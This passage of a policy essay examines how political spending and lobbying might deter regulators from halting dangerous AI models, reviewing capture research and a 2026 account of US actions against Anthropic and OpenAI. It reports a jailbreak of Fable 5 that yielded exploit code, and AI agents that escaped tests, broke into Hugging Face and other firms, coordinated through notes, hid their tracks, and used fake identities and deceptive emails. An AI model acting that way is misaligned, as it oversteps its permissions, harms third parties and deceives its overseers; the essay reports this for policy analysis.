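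The less favourable reading is that companies support mild laws to make stricter ones seem unnecessary. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for designating independent safety evaluators, but doesn't require developers to hire one. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and requires those auditors to meet independence standards. Neither law restricts what OpenAI may release. OpenAI announced its support after the legislature had passed both bills, when opposing them would have achieved little.

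Critics close to the White House suspect instead that the leading companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. OpenAI's proposal doesn't fit this well, because it would apply only to the few companies that build the most powerful models and would exempt start-ups and researchers. Anthropic's draft also covers only the largest developers. The critics might still be right about a start-up that became a serious rival, since it could grow large enough for the rules to apply.

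SB 813 and AB 1405 could become more important later, because Illinois will require outside audits from 2028 and Congress may do the same. Such audits achieve little without competent auditors, and California's laws may help to create that profession. Whether the laws forestall further regulation depends on how the companies respond when lawmakers propose it. Senator Klobuchar wants any Senate agreement to make developers work with government experts to test their models. If OpenAI and Anthropic back a version that includes a usable power to halt a model and leaves stricter state laws in place, the favourable reading will be much more convincing. The critics will have a good case if the companies insist on overriding those laws in exchange for a power that officials could hardly ever use.

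Some people who want stricter rules would accept part of that exchange. In late 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged AI safety advocates to trade broad preemption for federal rules on advanced models, arguing that the advocates' position would only get weaker. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, replied that advocates should give up state laws only on the subjects a federal law would cover. The July text of the FRONTIER Act was close to Hashim's proposal. Trahan's November revision offers the industry less, which suggests that Ball and Leicht underestimated how much stronger the advocates would become by waiting.

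### The European comparison

The European Union kept the kind of power that New York gave up. OpenAI lobbied European officials over the AI Act as they drafted it. In late 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the most general models. France and Germany had promising AI start-ups to protect. The final Act nevertheless gave the European Commission the power to take a model off the market.

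Companies then lobbied over the code of practice, which explains how developers can meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Legislators had already put the power to restrict models in the Act itself, so concessions in the code could not remove it. In New York, by contrast, the governor could demand a rewrite before the ban took effect.

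European officials also face different political consequences, because most of the companies they might act against employ far more people in California than in Europe. But if they withdrew a leading American model, they would have to expect retaliation from Washington.

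## Does political spending make regulators hold back?

Banks that lobby receive fewer severe orders from their supervisors than banks that don't, and companies with political connections face fewer cases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But most research on donations to legislators finds that the money changes little. None of this research covers anything quite like a halt order, so its relevance to AI depends on why the regulators held back.

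### A simple decision rule

The earlier formula for a halt order becomes simpler if we ignore false alarms. With *p* still the chance of serious harm, *B* the blame for it and *K* the political price, an official who thought only of herself would order a halt when

*p* × *B* > *K*.

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *B* or *K*. With *B* at 100 and *K* at 10, the official acts once *p* passes 10 percent. If the company's allies raise *K* to 30, she waits until *p* passes 30 percent. If the public then becomes angry enough about AI to double *B*, the threshold falls to 15 percent.

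The rise in *K* stops an official from ordering a halt only if they put the danger between 10 and 30 percent. An official who puts it at 50 percent gives the order at either value of *K*, and one who puts it at 2 percent gives it at neither. But that range includes a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe, which is a large risk to leave alone.

The rule leaves out several things, including blame for a false alarm. If that blame is 10, the bar in the first example rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent under the fuller formula. A halt may also fail, perhaps because thieves already have the model's weights or a rival is about to release something just as dangerous. If the order would prevent the harm only half the time, the official escapes only half the blame by issuing it, and the bar doubles to 20 percent. She might get some credit for trying, which would lower it again. The rule also allows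 only two choices, acting or doing nothing, when she can usually ask for another week of tests.

### How companies raise the price

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models influence through harassment rather than the more familiar exchange of donations for favours. In the model, a policymaker who wants re-election chooses good policies in all circumstances if no pressure group can harass her. If a "nasty" group can make her life unpleasant, she chooses them only in some circumstances. An honest and able official may therefore make a bad decision, and a needed reform may come late. In the rule above, the group's threat raises *K*.

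If this theory is right, an industry's spending is a poor measure of its influence. A donor who buys favours has to pay for each one, but a threat that works costs almost nothing because the donor doesn't have to carry it out. If Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores frightened twenty other legislators into silence, the donors paid nothing extra to silence them.

Threats may also affect who goes into government. *Plata o Plomo?* ("Silver or Lead?"; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) combines bribes and punishments in one model. In it, the risk of punishment makes public office less rewarding, so fewer able people want it. Something similar could happen at the government's AI testing centre, whose director lost his job after four days, although it was the White House that pushed him out.

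Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, explain how political spending can discourage a regulator even if no politician intervenes. An agency doesn't know how hard a company will fight a penalty. Any company can claim that it will fight hard, but political spending is more convincing because it is expensive. In their model, large donors obey the rules less than small ones do, yet the agency monitors them less. The model also predicts that companies with publicly visible problems will cut their political spending, presumably because the agency will have to act against them anyway.

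*Lobbying Against Enforcement*, Steel's study of the SEC, suggests that companies use politics to defend themselves. In Steel's model, a company learns it is under investigation and then decides how much to spend on politics. The spending makes a later case harder for the regulator to pursue. To test this, Steel used nearly two decades of data to compare changes in spending at companies that came under investigation with changes at other companies. Investigations raised average lobbying spending by about 32 percent. Companies under investigation also redirected donations towards incumbents, party and committee leaders, and members of the majority party, and their chief executives seem to have made similar changes in their own giving.

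This may be compatible with Gordon and Hafer's second prediction, although it seems to contradict it. Steel needed a freedom-of-information request to get some of the data, which suggests that many of the investigations weren't public. A company may still hope to discourage the regulator if its trouble isn't public, but may lose that hope once newspapers report it. Anthropic's record lobbying during its public disputes with the government fits Steel's pattern better than Gordon and Hafer's prediction, but the company had other reasons to lobby, so its spending can't settle the question.

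*Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* (Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2016) examined American electric utilities from 1999 to 2010. When more outside groups opposed a utility in regulatory hearings, it gave more to the state politicians who oversaw the regulators. The increase was larger when the regulators were inexperienced or close to reappointment. An AI company might likewise give more to politicians when the agency regulating it has a newly appointed director.

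### Evidence that regulators hold back

Gordon and Hafer tested their model on 63 privately operated nuclear plants, comparing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection records with the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence that larger donors complied less and received less monitoring, and "qualified support" for the prediction about visible problems. Nuclear power is a useful comparison for AI because it is also technically complex and carries a small risk of disaster. But 63 plants is a small sample, and less monitoring makes compliance harder to measure because inspectors have fewer chances to find violations. Skipping an inspection is also a much smaller concession than letting a dangerous reactor run.

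The best evidence on regulators' orders comes from banking. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) found that federal regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to take action against American banks that lobbied. The paper covers only severe actions against the bank itself. Most were cease-and-desist orders, which regulators can enforce in court and can issue even if a bank is only about to do something unsafe. These orders are the closest thing in this research to a halt order, though they usually leave the bank open.

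Lobbying could have this effect legitimately, because a bank knows its own condition better than its regulator does. If lobbyists pass on accurate good news, the regulator will rightly leave the bank alone. In the rule above, the lobbyists would be lowering *p*. But banks with good news to report should be sound, and Lambert reports in a summary for the Cato Institute that lobbying banks had a 12 percent higher risk of default and almost 50 percent lower returns on their assets. He concludes that the pattern fits favouritism better, though he can't fully rule out that the lobbyists were passing on accurate information.

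The 44.7 percent estimate may look more precise than it is. In an earlier draft, Lambert (2015) recorded 2,422 severe actions between 1999 and 2012. The 360 banks that lobbied accounted for only 1,355 observations (each covering one bank in one year), or 1.24 percent of the sample. At the average rate, they would have received about 30 severe actions, and a 44.7 percent cut would leave about 17. The published sample may differ somewhat, but the estimate probably depends on a dozen or so actions that regulators didn't take.

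Banks that lobby also differ from banks that don't. To account for this, Lambert used statistical stand-ins for the regulators' own ratings of each bank, and repeated his analysis without the largest banks. He also used two instruments, which are variables that should affect whether a regulator acts against a bank only by affecting whether the bank lobbies. They were the bank's distance from Washington and the number of offices it had when it entered the data. Both instruments could affect enforcement in other ways. Distance could reflect how badly the housing crash hit a region, and a bank that starts with many offices may remain harder to discipline because it is large.

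Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that companies with long-standing political connections, through donations and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties if they did. According to the International Business Times, she examined more than 7,300 corrections that companies made to their published accounts between 1996 and 2006, which often lead to investigations. A company whose political action committee gave $1 million more over five years was about half as likely to face an enforcement case.

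Correia's best evidence is that donations to politicians who could put pressure on the SEC had a stronger effect than other donations. If giving were simply a sign of a well-run company, the recipient shouldn't matter. She suggests that a well-known relationship with a powerful politician may be enough, since the SEC will expect trouble without being threatened. Still, the SEC may also hold back because companies that can afford another $1 million in donations can usually afford excellent lawyers, or because some corrections are innocent.

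The SEC can also avoid difficult opponents without neglecting its work. Scott Kimpel, a former SEC lawyer, told the newspaper that the SEC has only about 1,000 enforcement staff and can't pursue everyone. If two companies have broken the same rule and one will fight for years, a sensible manager may choose the other. The public loses something from that choice, but perhaps not much.

In *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (2008, published in a journal in 2011), Yu and Yu studied frauds that regulators and others eventually uncovered. They found that companies that lobbied escaped detection for 117 days longer on average than those that didn't, and that regulators were 38 percent less likely to be the ones who caught them. Fraudulent companies spent 29 percent more on lobbying during the fraud than at other times. A 90-day delay was worth about $36.5 million to a company that spent $2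 million a year on lobbying during a two-year fraud.

This evidence of restraint by regulators is weaker than Lambert's or Correia's. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, and it can't show that any regulator knew about a fraud and chose to wait. Yu and Yu suggest that lobbying might also help a company by winning looser accounting rules or better business conditions, either of which could keep it from failing and attracting attention. An AI company could likewise benefit from weak testing rules long before any official had to consider halting it.

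### Connected companies can also get closer attention

Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found the opposite pattern at the stage before any enforcement case, when SEC staff review companies' accounts and send letters asking about anything that worries them. Among otherwise similar companies between 2005 and 2012, those that made political donations had a 38.5 percent chance of receiving such a letter about their annual report, against 33.7 percent for the others. Reviews of donors also covered more topics, lasted longer and more often involved a supervisor.

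Heese and colleagues think the staff treat political connections as a warning sign. If the staff then get problems fixed early, fewer cases remain for the enforcement division, and connected companies would face fewer penalties without any favouritism. This seriously challenges Correia, but it can't easily explain why Lambert's banks stayed riskier than their competitors. If supervisors had quietly fixed those banks' problems, they should have become safer.

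Heese and colleagues also consider an explanation that may be more relevant to AI, which is that the SEC's staff were strict while its commissioners were lenient. The commissioners, who are political appointees, vote on enforcement cases but don't directly influence the letters. The researchers object that lenient commissioners can't by themselves explain why connected companies got more letters. That is true, but the staff could treat connections as a warning sign while the commissioners fear connected companies. In AI too, technical staff assess the danger and a political appointee signs the order, so a thorough test report wouldn't show that politics had no effect on the decision.

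### Why the money may buy less than it seems to

Companies spend little on politics compared with the many billions of dollars that federal decisions are worth to them. If they could reliably buy those decisions, they should be spending far more. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed the research on donations and votes in Congress, and found that only one in four studies supported the popular belief that money buys votes. Its own analysis found little relationship between donations and legislators' votes after accounting for differences between legislators and between their constituents. It argues that donors give much as people spend on other things they enjoy, and give more when their incomes rise.

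That paper predates super PACs and covers votes in Congress. A legislator who votes against a donor is one of hundreds and can blame the party or the voters, but an official who halts a company's model may have made the decision almost alone.

Stock prices offer another test. If a politician repays the companies that fund him, their shares should rise when he unexpectedly wins. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) found that companies don't benefit, on average, when a candidate they gave to is elected. Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight that even an apparent favour can be ambiguous. His example was energy companies, which gave to Trump and later benefited from one of his decisions, but Trump had strongly supported the industry from the start of his first campaign.

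Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, studied close special elections, which fill seats left vacant between regular elections, and got a different answer. Stock returns were 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points higher for companies that had backed the winner than for companies that had backed the loser. Special elections are useful for this comparison because their timing has little to do with the companies or with national politics. But there are few of them, and one friendly member of Congress seems unlikely to be worth 6.8 percent of a large company's value. Fowler and colleagues' result is a more believable description of ordinary donations.

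A company can frighten regulators even if it gains nothing from the average election. Gordon and Hafer's signal depends on the money spent, so it works even if the company's candidate loses. A threat against one official can also be valuable to a company even if most of its donations achieve nothing. Such a rare benefit would hardly show up in an average across many companies.

The record of **lobbying** is equally uncertain. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 policy issues in Washington over about four years and found only a weak connection between each side's resources and the outcome. Defending existing policy was a much larger advantage than having more resources, because most proposals for change failed. This fits the long fight over AI legislation, in which companies helped to block some laws but couldn't get Congress to pass preemption.

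It is less clear whom this advantage would favour in a fight over a halt order. Before the order, the model is running and the company only needs officials to do nothing. Once an official has signed the order, the company has to persuade someone to reverse it. A rule requiring approval before release would help the government further, since the model would stay off the market until an official agreed. Companies may therefore care more about who must act first than about how strict the safety standard is.

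Donors seem to get meetings more easily. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran an experiment with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members had given money to campaigns, but the group told only some offices, chosen at random, that they were donors, and told the others that they were constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to a meeting in 12.5 percent of cases when the office was told the members were donors, and in 2.4 percent when it was told they were constituents.

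The group assigned the offices at random, so either the donor label or chance explains the difference. The percentages come from only about a dozen meetings, and the experiment didn't test whether any meeting changed a vote. The heads of the leading AI companies also don't need to donate to get a meeting. A commerce secretary would take a call from OpenAI because of what the company makes. Donations might help OpenAI's critics more, because they can't count on anyone returning their calls.

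### Research on AI policy

Researchers have studied influence over AI policy mainly by asking people about it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which subjects policymakers discuss), thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information. The experts worried that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others.

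These interviews are a good guide to where influence might occur, but they can't show how strong it is or whether it has changed a decision. An expert who believes the industry dominates policy will naturally see its influence in many places. Seventeen people can't represent everyone who works on AI policy, and the interviews took place before the super PACs and the halt order of 2026.

Agenda-setting would affect a halt order mostly through *p*. If officials spend years discussing competition with China and hardly any time on how a model might escape control, they may not recognize the danger of escape when a tester describes it, even if no donor has threatened them. The bank and SEC studies might miss this kind of influence altogether, because they compare companies, and agenda-setting can affect every company in an industry alike.

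### From ordinary penalties to a halt order

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once had to decide whether to issue something very like a halt order. In the autumn of 2001, its inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they prepared an emergency order to shut it down. The commission's inspector general found that senior officials held off partly because they didn't want to hurt the plant's finances, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, a digest by the Society of Environmental Journalists. When workers checked the reactor in February 2002, they found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of its vessel.

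The case shows that regulators can hold back even when the possible harm is enormous and their own experts want to act, but not that the owner's political spending was the reason. Officials may worry about a company's finances because they fear its allies, but also because closing a power plant hurts workers and customers. Prosecutors have had the same worry about banks. According to the International Business Times, Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate panel it was "difficult to prosecute" the largest ones when charges could damage the economy, a remark he later softened. Leading AI companies could become hard to halt for this reason even if they never gave politicians money.

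The findings about ordinary penalties probably overstate what political spending could do in a case as visible as this, because political pressure has less effect when an official faces more blame for inaction. Suppose an official puts the danger of 50 models at 1 percent, 2 percent, and so on up to 50 percent. With blame for inaction (*B*) at 100, raising the political pressure against halting (*K*) from 10 to 30 cuts the number she halts from 40 to 20, close to the fall Lambert found among banks. With *B* at 200, the same rise cuts it only from 45 to 35.

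An official also can't avoid a difficult AI company by picking an easier one. The SEC can meet its goals with other cases, but if one company's model is dangerous, halting a weaker competitor's model doesn't remove the danger. Part of the restraint in the SEC studies may come from the agency choosing easier cases, and that part wouldn't carry over to AI.

Even in an emergency, however, regulators may hold back from acting against firms that lobby. In Lambert's earlier draft, lobbying banks had the greatest advantage during the banking crisis, when regulators were giving far more orders than usual. The comparison with AI is imperfect because those regulators had many banks to choose from.

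The most plausible effect of political spending on a halt order is delay. Refusing to act on a clear warning is risky for an official, while asking for another test looks responsible and carries little risk. The 117-day delay that Yu and Yu found was long enough for managers to sell shares before the bad news came out. A dangerous AI model could cause harm, or a thief could copy its weights, in much less time. A study that counted only whether officials eventually gave an order would miss the harm done while they delayed.

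An official also expects more blame if someone could later prove that she was warned. At Davis-Besse, the inspectors had drafted an order, so the inspector general could ask why nobody issued it. A written recommendation to halt a model would raise *B* in the same way. The White House has reportedly asked staff at the AI testing centre to report to it informally, which could lower *B* because it is hard to blame anyone for ignoring an unwritten warning.

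## What happened when the US government moved against leading AI firms in 2026?

Anthropic outspent OpenAI on federal lobbying in each of the first three quarters of 2026, yet it received the year's only known halt order against a leading AI firm. On June 12 a letter from the Commerce Department led the company to switch off two models for every customer, and the department lifted its restrictions 18 days later. The Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a new model. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from both companies broke into other organizations' computers, but no halt order over those break-ins was publicly known by early December.

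### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models. Both products used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several people said officials had told the company that this release would be the first test of Trump's order (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

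By Friday the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those talks private.

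Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos's full hacking abilities through Fable. Anthropic denies that the jailbreak did this. It says that when it repeated the exercise on other models, including two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its argument is more credible because more than 100 independent security experts made a similar one in an open letter.

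The two sides also disagree about Friday's phone calls. Officials say that Anthropic brushed off their concerns and claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, couldn't be reached because he was at a wellness retreat. One official told Politico, in a remark quoted by the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". People close to Anthropic say that there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. They say that on the first call officials gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

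The accounts are compatible on the main point, though. The officials wanted Fable off the market while Anthropic investigated, and Anthropic wanted to keep it available. Amodei turned down a request to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him this was "a bad decision", according to Politico reporting cited by Kahn (2026) in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*. Anthropic's side denies only that it refused to fix a flaw.

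The letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Two days earlier, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of advanced models, which made it hard for the company to object to the government having the power to block them.

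### A letter that needed few signatures

The Commerce Department's order was an "is-informed" letter, the confidential licence requirement described in the opening section. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that this letter had gone through no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

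Kessler wouldn't confirm that Jassy had called the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre. His answer leaves open whether anyone in the government had tried Amazon's method before the letter went out.

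The lack of formal review made the order easier to give. A company that wants to prevent an is-informed letter has to persuade a handful of people within hours, if it hears about the letter at all. A review might have caught a mistake, and it would have let other departments object. Some might have, since government agencies were among the first users to get Mythos back. Skipping review lets officials act quickly against a dangerous model, which is valuable, but it also lets an official who has misunderstood a report or dislikes the company act just as quickly.

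The order wasn't part of a general tightening of export controls. Kessler's bureau had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" because the same administration was loosening limits on sales of advanced chips to China.

An industry with good access to officials can evidently use it to report a danger as well as to play one down. A report by Amazon's researchers, and perhaps its chief executive's access to the White House, helped to bring about a halt order. In the earlier formula, Amazon raised *p*, the officials' estimate of the danger. There is no evidence that Amazon was trying to hurt a competitor, and it had something to lose from the shutdown because it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

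### Who paid for the shutdown

Anthropic said it had to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use its older models, so most of them lost only the company's best product. Security teams lost more, because Anthropic's partners had already used Mythos to find over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an opinion essay in Foreign Policy in Focus. The essay also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could do much the same things, stayed on sale throughout, giving OpenAI a commercial advantage.

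The order came at a bad time for Anthropic's owners, because the company was valued at $965 billion and had filed for a stock-market listing. Investors now had to consider the risk that the government would switch off its models again (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Foreign governments and companies lost access too, including allies that relied on Mythos to check critical systems. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch", according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". Foreigners can't vote against American officials, so their anger probably added less to the political price than the same anger among American voters would have.

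### Who pressed for the models' return

Anthropic did most of the work itself. It sent technical staff to Washington, including the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, and met with the government every day. Amodei stepped back after the first calls. Tom Brown, a co-founder, and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, who had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, took over the negotiations. After its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had also hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm known for its Republican connections.

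Politics affected even the technical argument. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert, to examine the jailbreak. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, responded by pointing out that she listed her pronouns on X and wore a hat supporting Democrats in her profile picture, neither of which affects whether she was right about the code.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, broke publicly with the policy in late June, after the White House had also asked OpenAI to delay a model. He wrote that the president had been right to favour innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Mythos was already back for some users when Axios reported his warning, so the warning probably didn't bring about that first concession, though he may have said the same in private earlier.

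The best-documented criticism from Congress came later still, at Kessler's July hearing, when the models had been back for about two weeks. Jayapal complained of ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. The hearing may make officials more careful next time, but it came too late to explain why they relented in June.

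### Safeguards, lobbying or a bargain?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls in two steps. On June 26 he allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos, including their foreign employees, and gave Anthropic's foreign employees access too, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. Mythos remained limited to approved American organizations while Anthropic negotiated access for others.

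In his letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

The new safeguards are a plausible reason for the reversal. Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognize the method in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time. The government's testing centre examined the classifier before Fable returned. Officials were separately worried about Mythos because they thought Anthropic had given it to a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. The list of approved users dealt with that worry before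 Mythos returned.

But the safeguards were probably only part of the reason. Anthropic says the testing centre found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the new classifier made Fable only a little safer. It did nothing about the other models that could produce the same code. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers, which CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, expects to make Fable less useful for defending computer systems.

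There is also little sign that lobbying worked by frightening anyone. Anthropic lobbied in the ordinary sense, since its staff spent two weeks trying to change officials' minds, but it had few political threats to make. In a leaked message to employees in March, Amodei had written that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because "we haven't donated to Trump", though he later apologized for the message's tone. The engineers' argument that the model was safe would have lowered *p* without raising the political price.

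Keeping the order in force was also becoming politically harder for the administration. Security experts had publicly disputed its reasoning, allies were complaining, and one venture capitalist told Axios that government control over releases was "hugely bearish" for investors. They would have objected regardless of how much Anthropic spent on lobbying.

The most likely explanation is that the two sides struck a bargain. Officials had complained from the first day about Anthropic's attitude as well as its software, and Anthropic eventually promised to cooperate on every future model. It also offered the government earlier access to its models, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for research. None of this was needed to fix one jailbreak. With the classifier in place, officials could say that the danger had passed, and they could point to Anthropic's promises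 as a result of the confrontation.

### The Pentagon designation

Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor because of a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Two formal notices followed on March 4, each under a different procurement law, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

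The designation threatened Anthropic's business with every company that works for the Pentagon, though it wasn't a halt order. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in sales (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). But many consumers switched from ChatGPT to Claude after OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended one of the designations in March and struck it down on August 27. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin found that the company's public criticism of the government had been a "substantial motivating factor" in the designation. In an internal memo, the Pentagon had given Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level.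 Lin concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

The Pentagon's actions also undercut its claim to fear the company. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology. In late March the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

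On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law in that case depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a company which builds restrictions into its model might block a military task (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The ruling also lets the Pentagon stop contractors using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, and the court had not decided two days later, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

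Lin's ruling is the best evidence from 2026 that political hostility changed how the government treated a leading AI firm, because she could read the government's documents instead of inferring motives from the outcome. The ruling doesn't show that hostility caused the June order, which a different department issued after a specific technical report. But Trump had already called Anthropic's staff "leftwing nut jobs", and officials in June didn't have to worry about offending a friend of the president.

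### The request to delay GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the June order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI released it to those partners on June 26, but said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the arrangement not quite "optimal". Because OpenAI complied, the government never had to decide whether to issue an order.

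OpenAI had much better connections than Anthropic. Its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to Trump's super PAC, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had won admirers around Trump by fighting regulation on behalf of cryptocurrency companies. OpenAI still had to delay the full launch of its newest product, GPT-5.6. Its connections may have earned it a politer approach, but there are other explanations. GPT-5.6 wasn't yet on the market, so officials could ask for a delay without cutting anyone off, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that said no.

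### After the July break-ins

In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, investigators later found that nearly 700 agents had taken part and tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic then revealed that its models had got into three companies' systems, and in early August Meta became the third developer to report a break-in (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

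Britain's AI Security Institute also counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during tests in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including some of those that involved fake identities and deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the tests don't show how Mythos behaves for ordinary users. The Commerce Department had blocked Mythos 5 only weeks earlier, but no new order followed the tests.

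Trump said that he was considering controls, and the White House said that it was following events. On August 4, officials presented the leading companies with the voluntary review framework Trump had ordered in June, but kept the text private. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, according to Nolan.

Such a review would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's researchers traced it to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A company could have the same kind of accident months before it had anything ready to submit.

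Trump told a technology conference in mid-September that fears about AI were "a hoax". On September 29 he signed the White House accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits. At the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that such promises can come to define what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

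On December 3 the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will keep its models from entering other systems unexpectedly. By January 31, 2027, a committee of each company's board should meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures address the July break-ins, but the government has not stated a penalty for missing a deadline. In November the task force discussed how to encourage reports of AI-powered attacks but did not announce any requirement to report them.

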